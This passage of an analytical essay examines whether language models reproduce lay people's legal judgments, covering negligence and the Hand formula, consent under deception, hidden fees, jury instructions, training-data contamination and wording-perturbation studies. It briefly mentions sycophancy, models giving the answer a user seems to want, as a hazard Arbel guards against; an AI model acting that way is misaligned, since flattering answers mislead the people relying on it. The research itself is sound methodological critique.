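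| Five: farmer, with the calculation done for participants | $90 or $9,000 | 6.26 | 4.95 |

In four of the five experiments, people were clearly harsher when the omitted precaution was cheap. An earlier study by Shoham Choshen-Hillel, Ehud Guttel and Alon Harel, which Jaeger describes, had a similar result. In one of its scenarios, a farmer gains $5,000 by spraying fruit trees, but the spray exposes neighbouring farms to expected losses of either $100 or $7,000. Participants more often found the spraying unreasonable when the expected losses exceeded the farmer's gain.

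So the finding that cost makes no difference does not hold for lay judgment in general. Jaeger suggests that information about common practice may have outweighed cost in 2021, and that the effect of cost appeared once that information was removed. This seems right, though none of the later studies tested it by giving people both kinds of information. Wu and colleagues don't help here because they did not vary the cost of anything, although they adapted some of their stories from earlier studies, including Jaeger's 2021 article, and cite that article for the view that people understand reasonableness as what people tend to do.

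The experiment in which cost had no significant effect was the only one with a company as the defendant. All the defendants in Jaeger's first experiment in 2021 were companies too. People may excuse an individual for not buying an expensive safety net but expect a company to pay for one, which would fit Viscusi's results. Jaeger raises this possibility but also says the result could be due to chance. No single experiment compared the two kinds of defendant.

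Even where cost affected their judgments, people were far from applying the Hand formula. In one case, the safer method would have cost Dylan $100,000 and eliminated only a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800. Under the formula he is clearly not negligent, but 44% of participants still judged that he was. Jaeger regards the measured cost effects as an upper limit on cost-benefit reasoning, because a juror could condemn someone for skipping a $4 or $6 precaution simply because it is almost free, without comparing its cost with the expected loss.

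People also gave the probability of harm more weight than it has in the formula. In Experiment Four, the average rating was 5.82 when the risk of a landslide was 60% and 4.41 when it was 0.6%, and the gap appeared whether or not the precaution was cost-justified. Jaeger links this to a Kant-inspired tradition in legal theory, according to which it is wrong to impose a significant risk on others without their consent, however expensive the risk is to avoid. Participants in Experiment Five were told which method cost-benefit analysis recommended, to rule out the possibility that they simply couldn't do the sums, but probability still had an extra effect.

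These results support Arbel's explanation in one way but weaken the evidence for it in another. The newer models' cost effect looked like a departure from human judgment when the only benchmark was Jaeger's null result from 2021, but it now looks less like one. With personas, cost moved the models' ratings by about 21% of the scale, and it moved people's ratings by 11% to 23% in the four 2025 experiments where its effect was significant. But the people were reacting to costs that differed at least a hundredfold, and the models to costs that differed threefold, so the models still appear to be more sensitive to cost. The results also make the test less informative. If ordinary people take account of cost too, then giving it some weight is no longer a sign that a model is drawing on economics texts, and giving it less weight than custom is no longer such a distinctive human trait.

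The tendency to side with the majority could also turn a small human cost effect into a large one in a model. In Jaeger's Experiment One of 2021, most jurors found negligence in three of the four combinations of commonness and cost, and cleared the defendant only when the precaution was both rare and not worth its cost. A model that always gave the majority verdict with a confidence of 7 would show commonness and cost effects of 7.5 points each, although the jurors' cost effect was only 1.11. Arbel's newer models in default mode had commonness and cost effects of 8.50 and 6.75.

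That resemblance may well be a coincidence, because the majorities were narrow when the precaution was rare and the pattern did not recur in Experiment Two. Still, the example shows that a model could learn entirely from ordinary people's verdicts and yet produce verdicts that depend on cost much more than theirs do. If a model did learn this way, cost should change its verdicts only when the precaution is rare.

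### A lie about the goods and a lie about the terms

Arbel tried the same approach on consent, using an experiment that the law professor Roseanna Sommers published in 2020. A customer wants to buy something to earn reward points for a trip. He hardly cares what it is, since he plans to give it to charity. In one version, the shop assistant lies about the product, so the customer thinks he is buying a bicycle when he is actually buying a camera. Arbel calls this an essential lie. In the other version, the assistant describes the product truthfully but falsely claims that the purchase will earn points. This is a material lie, one about a term the customer cares about.

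People's answers seem paradoxical. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the lie about the points as mattering more to the customer than the lie about the product (6.31 against 5.46), yet they also thought he had consented more when the lie was about the points (4.72 against 3.68). Arbel suggests that people think of consent in a formal way. In their view, the customer consented if he agreed to buy this camera, even if somebody cheated him on the terms.

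Arbel gave the story to eight models, randomly dividing 202 personas between the two versions. Taken together, the models reproduced both halves of the paradox.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered: people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered: models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Whether the customer consented: people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
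| Whether the customer consented: models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Six of the eight models showed the complete paradox, giving higher consent ratings for the lie about the points and also rating that lie as mattering more. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the lie about the points as mattering more, but its consent ratings barely differed between the versions. The remaining model gave higher consent ratings for that lie but did not rate it as mattering more. Without personas, seven models gave it higher consent ratings and all eight rated it as mattering more.

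Arbel reports a p-value of about 3.5%, which is the chance of getting at least seven heads from eight fair coins. The test is one-sided, and counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the figure to 7%. The models are also not independent, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Most of the models that Arbel tested for the 2025 version had failed to reproduce the paradox, so the result again depends on which models one tests. The later result is fairly convincing about the direction of the pooled ratings, but their shift in consent was about a third the size of the human one.

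Arbel's interpretation depends on the claim that legal doctrine predicts the opposite. If a lie that matters more to the victim should do more damage to consent, somebody reciting doctrine would see less consent when the lie was about the points. But lawyers have long treated deception about the nature of a transaction as especially destructive of consent, and Arbel himself cites the provisions. Under the second Restatement of Torts, consent is ineffective if it results from a misrepresentation about the "essential character" of the conduct. Under the second Restatement of Contracts, a fraudulent or material misrepresentation generally makes a contract voidable, meaning it stands unless the deceived party cancels it.

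A camera sold as a bicycle is closer to the first rule, and a false promise of points fits the second. A model that had learned these rules and applied them loosely would rate consent lower for the lie about the product, as people and most of the models did. The rules don't fit the story perfectly, since the torts provision covers consent to conduct such as being touched and a purchase falls under contract law, but they don't predict the opposite result. The story also makes clear that the customer wants the points, so a model needs only to understand the story to rate that lie as mattering more, which is the other half of the paradox.

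Arbel also relies on what Sommers calls the canonical view, that material deception defeats consent. This view doesn't clearly rank the two lies. If anything, it implies that consent should be rated low in both versions, because both lies concern something a buyer would normally want to know. The models rated consent low in both, at 2.08 and 2.42, while people rated it above the midpoint of the scale for the lie about the points. On this measure the models were closer to the canonical view than to the public. Arbel speculates that post-training lowered the models' consent ratings, so the low ratings may not come from legal texts, but they aren't a sign of lay judgment either.

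### A hidden fee

The other replication comes closer to a proper test, because it has separate benchmarks for lay people and lawyers. In a 2020 study, Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers described a consumer who discovers a charge of $2.99 on his debit payments. He had been told, aloud and in writing, that there would be no such charge, but the fine print allowed it. They asked 56 lay people recruited online and 55 students and graduates of the Harvard and Yale law schools how far he had consented to the charge, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it.

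The lay participants were what Arbel calls contract formalists. They thought the fine print was more binding than it is, even though they found the charge unfair. In Arbel's 2026 replication, all eight models rated enforceability highest, then consent, then fairness. The lawyers ranked the three questions in the same order, although Arbel presents it as the structure of lay reasoning about contracts. The models could therefore have got the order from either group, and their agreement with one another doesn't help determine which.

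Lay people and lawyers differed in the level of their ratings, so the comparison with the models has to be on level too. On the three questions combined, five of the eight models were closer to the lay participants than to the lawyers. Eight coin tosses would give at least five heads about 36% of the time, so this split falls well short of supporting Arbel's conclusion that the models "speak in lay registers".

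The results differed by question. On consent, the models' average fell about midway between those of lay people and lawyers. On fairness, the models' ratings were significantly harsher than lay people's and apparently closer to the lawyers', though they varied a lot. On enforceability, the models' average did not differ significantly from lay people's. This last result is the most favourable to Arbel, because a model that relied on legal knowledge should have rated the charge as less likely to be enforced by a court than lay people did. But with only eight models, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

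Personas brought the average model about 0.3 points closer to lay people on each question, and six of the eight models moved in that direction overall. The personas did not significantly change the models' distance from the lawyers, so they may have made the models sound somewhat more like lay people but no less like lawyers.

Comparing levels also brings back the problem that a model's 6 may not mean what a person's 6 means. Arbel avoided this problem in the other two studies by comparing only directions. If models generally use the lower part of a scale for anything that involves deception, their fairness ratings could resemble lawyers' ratings even if they shared none of the lawyers' legal beliefs.

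### How far legal texts disagree with lay people about cost

The contrast between lay judgment and legal texts is stronger for negligence, but still weaker than Arbel's argument requires. Courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, and many judges have given cost a small role or none. Jaeger cites the legal historian Gary Schwartz, who studied nineteenth-century decisions in New Hampshire and California and found no case in which expense alone excused a defendant for leaving out a precaution. In the English case of Bolton v. Stone (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman on the road outside. Lord Reid thought it right to consider how likely such an injury was and how serious it might be, but not how difficult it would have been to prevent.

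Law professors do not especially favor cost as a test of reasonableness either. Arbel mentions a 2023 survey by Eric Martínez and Tobia in which legal academics mostly thought that reasonableness should depend on a mixture of ordinary practice and what is good or fair, and were much less keen on efficiency. Tobia found a similar hybrid view among lay people.

In the 2025 version, Arbel drew a narrower contrast, with what "many economic texts" teach. That is easier to defend, since the strict Hand formula leaves custom out. But a model could learn to give custom more weight than cost from judges and law professors as well as from ordinary people, so a departure from the economic rule can't by itself show which of them it learned from.

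## The view that models repeat legal and economic texts

A sceptic can reply to Arbel that a model can rate negligence without understanding how ordinary people judge it. The model's training text contains many lawsuits and commentaries on lawsuits, and it could repeat what it learned there. Its ratings would then depend on which texts it learned from, because trial judges and economists describe negligence very differently.

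Models may be engaged in economic recital, which means repeating what law and economics texts say. Jaeger's 2021 vignettes supply the burden, the probability and the loss, so a model that had learned the strict Hand formula could calculate its answer from them. Its judgments would depend heavily on cost and very little on commonness.

The other possibility is doctrinal recital, in which a model repeats the rules in cases, restatements and jury instructions. Such a model would associate negligence with a lack of "ordinary care" and treat a departure from custom as evidence of negligence, so it should show a substantial commonness effect. Legal scholars disagree about how much courts actually consider cost, so it is unclear whether the model should also show a cost effect.

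### Jury instructions

Jurors in a negligence case learn the legal standard from the judge's instructions. Kelley and Wendt (2002), in *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence*, surveyed the standard instructions of every state except Texas and West Virginia. Committees made up mostly of judges and trial lawyers write these instructions and try to state the law as their state's highest court has laid it down.

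Most of the instructions define negligence in terms of ordinary care and what a careful or prudent person would do. New York's defines it as a "lack of ordinary care", meaning a failure to use the care that a reasonably prudent person would have used in the same circumstances. One of Wisconsin's two versions equates ordinary care with the care that "the great mass of mankind" exercises. A model that applied those words literally would first consider what most people do.

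Only Louisiana's jury instructions contain a cost-benefit test, under which jurors may weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the social importance of what the defendant was doing. That passage is optional, while the passages before and after it, about the ordinarily prudent person, are mandatory. But seven states have an instruction on custom. In California, jurors should consider whether the defendant followed the custom of a place or business, though custom is "not necessarily controlling".

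Kelley and Wendt conclude that jurors would take such instructions as a request to work out how reasonably careful people in their community actually behave, rather than to weigh costs against benefits. This is their own interpretation of the wording, since they knew of no research on how jurors understand it, and Kelley had argued since 1990 that negligence means breaking a community's safety conventions. But the wording is what matters for predicting what a model would repeat. A model that had learned about negligence only from these instructions would probably judge much as Jaeger's jurors did in 2021, responding strongly to how common a behavior is and only a little to cost.

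### Appellate opinions and legal scholarship

Gilles describes a large gap between jury instructions and the law in restatements and appellate opinions, which typically interpret negligence in cost-benefit terms. Part of the evidence comes from Gary Schwartz, who found no nineteenth-century case in which expense alone excused a defendant and later took charge of drafting the third Restatement. In notes to an early draft, he showed that the leading treatises and judicial opinions in a majority of states accepted a balancing approach, and that no state's cases clearly rejected it. The draft itself went further than the earlier restatements by dropping the reasonable person from the main text and mentioning the idea only in the comments, according to Perry (2001) in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Negligence Standard*.

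Other scholars think that the formula matters much more to professors than to courts. Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, law professors who became federal appeals judges in Chicago, both endorsed it from the bench. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, reports that neither had managed to use it to decide negligence in a single case, and that none of their colleagues on the court had tried. In an earlier article cited by Jaeger, Wright observes that the cost-benefit test is prominent in secondary authorities, which are mainly the work of academics. A torts casebook on Open Casebook introduces the barge case as "famed among legal scholars but typically unknown to senior practitioners".

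The formula does sometimes help a litigant. Atiq (2026), in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, describes Maria Calles's claim against Scripto, a maker of cigarette lighters. Calles argued that childproofing the lighters would have cost $50 million and avoided $200 million to $270 million in damage from deaths and injuries by fire. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a jury could find negligence on those facts, and the parties then settled. The court did not decide that Scripto was negligent, so the case only partly answers Wright. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, rejects the usual academic account of the formula's role but still treats cost-benefit analysis as the main constraint on what juries may find.

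Schwartz and Wright can both be largely right. An appellate judge can write that care depends on weighing risk against burden without putting figures into the formula B < PL. A model that had learned from such opinions would treat cost as relevant and custom as evidence, so its judgments would respond to both.

| Texts the model repeats | Predicted commonness effect | Predicted cost effect |
|---|---|---|
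| Law and economics, with a strict Hand formula | Little or none | Large |
| Restatements and appellate opinions | Moderate | Moderate to large |
| Jury instructions | Large | Little or none |

In Arbel's February 2026 results, common practice strongly affected the models' ratings, on average more than cost did. This is good evidence against the view that models recite economic texts, but no evidence against the view that they recite legal doctrine, which also predicts an effect of common practice. A model that had learned from both jury instructions and appellate opinions should respond to common practice and cost, as these models did in default mode.

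Arbel misses this because he treats doctrine and economics as one body of teaching. To show that doctrine gives cost priority over custom, he quotes a 1903 opinion in which Justice Holmes wrote that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do, but that "a standard of reasonable prudence" determines what they ought to do. Holmes limits the authority of custom here but doesn't mention cost. Arbel's other citation is to a sentence in which Gilles explains what the Hand formula requires, from an article that also describes how little of the formula reaches juries.

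### The cost effect as a sign of legal learning

The best evidence in the negligence results that models learned from legal texts is how strongly cost affected their judgments. The effect was well above the range estimated for people from Jaeger's 2021 data, and it was even larger when the models answered without personas. That increase would make sense if chatbots normally answer more like lawyers than jurors and personas partly hide this. Arbel suggests that models may have learned from doctrinal sources that cost should matter, and may give it more weight than lay people do.

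But people also responded to cost in Jaeger's 2025 experiments, so only the size of the models' response needs explaining. One possible explanation that doesn't involve legal texts is that the vignettes contain figures that can be multiplied, and language models are better at multiplying them, or at least more willing to, than people filling in an online survey.

Two of those experiments, which used the same dispute between farmers, give some support to this idea. Ratings differed between cheap and expensive precautions by 0.79 points when participants had to do the calculation themselves and by 1.31 points when the vignette included the result. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but people may give cost more weight when they don't have to calculate it themselves.

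A model can calculate costs itself instead of repeating legal or economic texts. Arbel singles out Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for their unusually large cost effects, and both are designed to work through a problem in writing before they answer. With only seven models in the study, this could easily be a coincidence. If it isn't, the cost effect may reflect arithmetic more than doctrine. In that case, a persona might shrink the effect because a model playing someone with a high-school education does less arithmetic.

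### Fixed answers about reasonable amounts

The survey by Patel and colleagues provides a different kind of evidence because American law answers some of its questions. The researchers asked each model each of the 25 questions twenty times. When they asked people and models for reasonable amounts, they told them to imagine judging in a legal setting for a legal purpose.

The models' answers differed detectably from people's in overall distribution on 23 of the 25 questions and in spread on 20. On 19 questions, one group tended to give larger numbers than the other. Most of these differences were moderate, and Patel and colleagues conclude that models track human judgments fairly well.

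On several questions, though, the models gave nearly the same answer every time. Besides the landlord's 24 hours' notice, they answered 12 months for a non-compete agreement (which stops a former employee from working for competitors), 5% of a car maker's profits for extra safety features, $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park, and zero data breaches. Patel and colleagues write that the models "treat a legal standard like a legal rule". The researchers doubt that training data contain the answers to such questions the way they contain the minimum age of a US senator.

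A model that answers 24 hours to the landlord question may well be repeating the law, since statutes in California and Ohio presume that 24 hours is reasonable notice. The model could have learned the figure from sources other than legal texts, because leases, advice sites for tenants, and tenants arguing with their landlords online also repeat it.

Other answers can be compared with the law in the same way.

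| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median | Closest number in American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant for removal | 10 | 90 | 90, the period federal law allows for removal after an order |
| Months of a non-compete agreement | 6 | 12 | 12, the general maximum in Massachusetts and Utah |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 | 10, from the 70 days in the federal Speedy Trial Act |
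| Minutes of a traffic stop | 12 | 15 | No general limit |
| Percentage of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15 | 5 | None |

The detention question gives the most striking result. The median model answer is 90 days, exactly the statutory period, which most people have presumably never heard of. The typical human answer is 10 days. These answers are wildly different, although Patel and colleagues say that the typical model and human answers were not wildly different on any question. A randomly chosen model answer is longer than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time. The models' answers varied widely, and half were at least 60 days away from 90.

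Patel and colleagues take the longer detentions, waits for trial and traffic stops as signs that models favour the government. They also see a possible lean towards corporations in the non-compete and safety answers. Some of this apparent bias could be knowledge of the law. Legislators allow 90 days for removal and, in some states, 12 months for a non-compete agreement, and a model that knew this would look more favourable to governments and employers than people who didn't. Knowledge of the law can't explain the safety answer, or why the models put the chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again at 30%, while people put it at 50%.

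The matches are also weaker evidence than they look, because the fifty US states have so many rules that many round numbers will match one. For example, Arkansas's rules of criminal procedure mention 15 minutes for stopping a suspect. But the US Supreme Court has declined to set a fixed limit for such stops, and 15 minutes is an obvious guess, not far from the 12 minutes people gave.

Giving the same answer every time does not show that a model is repeating the law. The $50 permit, the 5% for safety and the absence of data breaches have no obvious legal source. Patel and colleagues suggest that models give similar answers because developers train them by similar methods on overlapping web text. At least half of the people also gave the same answer as one another on data breaches.

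The models' median answer about GPS tracking contradicts the law. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car is a search, which normally requires a warrant. A model repeating that decision should have given zero as the longest time police may track a car without a warrant. The models' median answer was instead twice as long as people's.

The survey suggests that models repeat a legal number when the law has a well-known one and the question points to it. It does not show that models judge carelessness by reciting rules, since negligence law mostly has no such numbers.

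### A model as an appeals judge

*Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, tested whether a model puts legal rules ahead of other considerations. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

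Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The opposite had been true of the federal judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one that follows legal rules and precedents regardless of feelings about the parties.

This result is good evidence that a model can follow the law where something else sways experienced human judges. It is weaker evidence that the model recites legal texts, because the case materials included the precedent and the model didn't need to remember it. The model also had the role of a judge, whose job includes following precedent. Law students who had taken part in the earlier experiment behaved much as GPT-4o did, so the contrast is as much between novices and experienced judges as between machines and humans.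 But the students had learned their law mainly from books, as sceptics believe the model has.

Jaeger's vignettes also resemble legal cases, with a plaintiff, a defendant and a verdict to reach. If a courtroom setting is enough to make the models answer in a formalist way, they may have judged Dolman Transportation differently from how they would judge a neighbour who forgot to clear the ice from his steps.

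### How much legal text models learn from

Anyone can find the relevant legal texts online. For instance, the Illinois Supreme Court's *Illinois Pattern Civil Jury Instructions* are free to download and include a chapter called "Negligence and Ordinary Care". Developers of the leading models don't publish how much of their training text is legal, so the best available figures come from other researchers' open collections.

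*The Pile* (2020), by Leo Gao and colleagues, describes a collection of about 825 gibibytes of training text, of which about 51, or 6%, are American court opinions. *Dolma* (2024), by Luca Soldaini and colleagues, describes a more recent collection of about 3 trillion tokens. It has no separate legal component, although its web pages must include some law. Posts from Reddit, the discussion site, make up about 3%. The legal share therefore depends heavily on what the compilers chose to include. Where they included law, it was mostly court opinions, which makes models more likely to recite legal doctrine than economics. Only a fraction of those opinions are about negligence.

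It would be a mistake to infer that legal texts have little influence because they are a small part of the whole. A model predicts what comes next from the text in front of it, so what matters is how common legal texts are among texts that resemble the question. Suppose that 6% of passages in the training data are legal, and that a passage with a plaintiff, a defendant and a disputed precaution is fifty times as likely to occur in a legal text as elsewhere. The legal share of such passages is then

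(0.06 × 50) / (0.06 × 50 + 0.94 × 1) ≈ 0.76,

or about three-quarters. The factor of fifty is invented, but it shows how a small part of the training data could dominate the answers to questions that sound like lawsuits. It also suggests why a persona might matter, since it makes the text in front of the model look less like a law report. Tracing particular answers back to training texts would be a more direct way to settle the matter.

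### Replies to the sceptic

Arbel's main defence against the claim that models recite texts is that he measures how ratings change between separate sessions. A model may have learned from case law that reasonable care requires salting an icy sidewalk, but it has no information about which fact the experimenter will vary. This is a good answer to the worry that models repeat memorised verdicts, but they could still be applying a memorised rule. If a model has learned that departing from custom is evidence of negligence, its rating will be higher in the sessions where the precaution is common, even without information about the other sessions.

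A better reply to the view that models repeat legal and economic texts is that it can explain almost any combination of effects that commonness and cost have on a model's judgments. Its defenders can assume whatever mix of jury instructions, appellate opinions and economics fits the results. The view is testable only if someone fixes the mix in advance, perhaps from the training text.

The jury instructions also leave the hardest part of the judgment to the jury. Michigan judges tell jurors that the law does not specify what a reasonably careful person would do in the circumstances: "That is for you to decide." Repeating this instruction would not give a model a verdict. In Jaeger's cases, the model could reach one from the meaning of "ordinary" alone, since a precaution that 90% of companies take is plainly ordinary. But most accounts of accidents don't state how many people would have taken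 a precaution. To judge those, the model would need to know what people usually do and what they expect of one another, and it could learn much of that from writing by people who have never read a jury instruction.

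## The view that models recognise published studies and familiar wording

A model could also agree with Jaeger's jurors because its training data described their judgments. The 2021 article, which includes the vignettes and results, has been free to download since it came out. Jaeger writes in the abstract that participants' judgments depended on what other people did and "never depended on whether precautions were cost-justified". A model that had memorised this could answer as ordinary people did without judging the cases itself.

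Researchers call this problem contamination, meaning that the training data contain the test material or its published results. A model that has memorised the vignettes may recognise Dolman Transportation and its trucks, but one that has learned only the conclusion could apply it even to a story it has never seen. Models are more likely to learn the conclusion than the vignettes, because it is short and other scholars repeat it.

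A model may also give the expected answer without remembering the study. Accounts of real accidents rarely include what share of other companies would have acted differently, so including it hints at the expected answer. If a story includes the detail that 90% of other companies would have bought the safer trucks, a reader who knows nothing about negligence can guess that the expected answer is "negligent".

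### Arbel's three safeguards

Arbel warns that models may have read "the academic studies we seek to replicate", and is also aware of sycophancy, their tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. To guard against these dangers, Arbel puts each vignette to the model in a separate session, compares ratings between versions of a vignette instead of taking each rating at face value, and has the model answer as a persona.

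Separate sessions stop a model from making its answers look consistent, but a new session erases only the conversation. The model keeps what it learned in training because its parameters are the same in every session.

The comparison between versions removes some effects of memory but not others. Suppose a model's rating is m + g(x), where m is what it remembers about such cases, perhaps a harsh verdict from a law report, and g(x) is what it adds because a share x of other companies would have taken the precaution. The difference between the two versions is

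(m + g(90%)) − (m + g(10%)) = g(90%) − g(10%),

so the remembered verdict m drops out. A remembered finding doesn't. If the model has read that people are harsher when a precaution is common, that knowledge is part of g, and the comparison measures it along with everything else.

Personas add variety, but they don't remove a model's knowledge. Mary Alvarez has presumably never read the *Alabama Law Review*, but the model playing her may have learned from it. Telling a model to answer as an ordinary person could even make Jaeger's conclusion more relevant, because it concerns how ordinary people answer. In the February 2026 results, personas raised the commonness effect and lowered the cost effect. Both changes fit the abstract's summary of lay judgment, but they would also fit a model that had learned lay judgment from other sources, so they don't favour either explanation.

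Arbel's introduction also recommends using scenarios that are unlikely to appear in the training data. The negligence study instead used Jaeger's four lawsuits, because those were the ones with human ratings.

### Small changes to familiar moral scenarios

Arbel supports the case for simulated people partly with a 2023 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.95 between models' and people's moral judgments. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly.) *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a close match would hold after small changes in wording.

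Researchers changed a few words in each of 30 one-sentence scenarios, so that the sentence looked much the same but meant something very different. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the changed sentences, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each. The researchers told both the people and the models that surprising words were not errors.

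| Change in wording | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Executing → laying off a squad of surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 → 0.04 | −4.00 → −3.61 |
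| Leaving children alone in a hot car for two hours → two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |

All four models agreed almost perfectly with people on the original sentences, but much less closely on the changed ones. One of the four, Centaur, is a version of Llama trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments, and it did no better than ordinary Llama.

| | Average size of the change in rating | Correlation with people, original sentences | Correlation with people, changed sentences |
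|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

People's ratings of the original sentences had a correlation of 0.54 with people's ratings of the changed ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the changed sentences had a correlation of 0.53 with those same human ratings. The model therefore predicted what people thought of the changed sentences no better than the old human ratings did.

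The models also differed in which wording changes affected their judgments. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4o-mini's judgments changed little, and on different sentences. Llama's and Centaur's changed about half as much as people's and in similar ways to each other, but the pattern differed significantly from that of people. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from how similar two texts look, without accounting enough for what the texts mean.

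The drop in correlation somewhat overstates the failure. People placed most of the changed sentences nearer the middle of the scale, and correlations tend to fall when there is less variation to predict. Some of the changed sentences are also very odd, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, which a reader could reasonably take for a mistake despite the warning. But the phrase "rightfully convicted prisoners" is clear, and GPT-4o-mini rated releasing them almost as favourably as freeing the innocent.

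So a model can match people almost perfectly on familiar scenarios and still have a poor grasp of what makes them right or wrong. This weakens the 2023 correlation as support for Arbel. The finding applies less well to Arbel's newer results, because the four models date from 2024 or earlier and their judgments moved too little. Jaeger's vignettes also differ by only a few words and figures. A model that recognised the truck story and overlooked the changed percentage would show a commonness effect near zero. The August 2025 models came close to that, with effects averaging less than one point. The February models' judgments moved almost twice as far as people's, so those models did not overlook the change.

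*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reports a similar weakness with the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley. When the dilemma was retold as a story about an airplane crash, most models' answers differed from their answers to the classic version. However, the classic version asked whether the action was moral, while the airplane version asked the model to choose, which may explain part of the mismatch.

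A judge who follows the meaning of a case should also give the same verdict when only the wording changes. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested this on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, using two rewordings of each dilemma in a random sample. A model's most frequent answer stayed the same across all three wordings in 50% to 75% of dilemmas, but the ranking of the dilemmas hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.87. Such models are fairly reliable when researchers average over many cases, but Jaeger's design has only four.

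Stable answers can be ambiguous too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes an experiment that made superficial, morally irrelevant changes to a published scenario about insider trading. The changes strongly affected how often four of the models broke the rule against insider trading. Three others, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, never broke it in 27,000 trials. They may be firmly disposed against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to recognise that scenario and refuse. The main study used new scenarios for this reason.

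### Direct tests of memory

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested directly whether 21 models had memorised four standard psychological questionnaires, including one on people's moral concerns. In one task, they gave a model only a questionnaire's name and an item number, and asked for the item's text. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the real items than a general description of the trait would have been (a similarity of 0.31, against 0.32).

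In another task, models had to fill in the most informative word of an item, which had been hidden. They succeeded 39% of the time on average, but GPT-5 reached 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in Arbel's February study, reached 64%. Some of these successes could be guesses from context. The models were also almost perfect at identifying which trait an item measured, and the most advanced ones could choose answers that came very close to a specified score.

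Han and colleagues count all of this as contamination, but the last two abilities don't require memory. Anyone who reads the item "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can tell that it is about extraversion and can answer it so as to seem outgoing. This matters more for the negligence experiments than the memory results do, because a model can work out what a test measures without having seen it.

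Jaeger's vignettes are probably harder to memorise than these questionnaires. Han and colleagues found the strongest contamination in the two questionnaires they think are most widely available online, whereas the vignettes come from a single law review article. Still, the hidden-word task would be easy to adapt to the vignettes, and Arbel's methods include no similar test.

The developers of Centaur used a different check on the experiments in their collection, which they describe in *Centaur* (2024). It follows the running total of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to each successive token. The total falls whenever a token is hard to predict. The check fits the curve

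f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx)),

where x is the position in the text, A is how far the total eventually falls and B is how quickly it levels off. If a model has memorised a passage, a few words are enough for it to predict the rest, so the curve levels off early and B is high. None of the experiments crossed the threshold for suspicion. But this method detects memorised wording, and would miss a model that remembered only how an experiment came out.

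*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a more indirect test. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini where they should submit papers that the journal *Science* had already published. The model never proposed *Science* when it could name any journal, and chose it only 12% of the time from a list of four, below the 25% expected by chance. However, a model could easily remember a result without remembering which journal published it.

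### Published and unpublished experiments

If an experiment wasn't public when a model was trained, the model can't have memorised its results. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each version of the material, and compared the simulated differences between versions with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data.

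This is strong evidence that models don't need to remember an experiment to predict its outcome. It is particularly relevant because Hewitt and colleagues, like Arbel, compared answers between versions. But a high average across many topics doesn't guarantee success on each one. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method had limitations with social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are close to negligence.

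A model can also predict people's judgments without sharing them. It may correctly predict that jurors will ignore cost and still give cost a lot of weight when asked for its own opinion. GPT-4 was simulating samples of Americans, so its success supports Arbel's runs with personas more than those in default mode. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* warns against "interpreting alignment as explanation", which is relevant here because a successful prediction shows little about how the model arrived at it.

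### Whether recall would reproduce the published figures

If the models were reproducing Jaeger's results, their effects should have been close to the published ones. Both effects were much larger in the February models, which is evidence against recall.

This makes it very unlikely that the models based their answers on memorised averages from Jaeger. A model would have had to convert the averages back into verdicts and confidence ratings, for example "negligent" with a confidence of 4 when the precaution was common (15 points) and "not negligent" with a confidence of 0 when it was rare (10 points).

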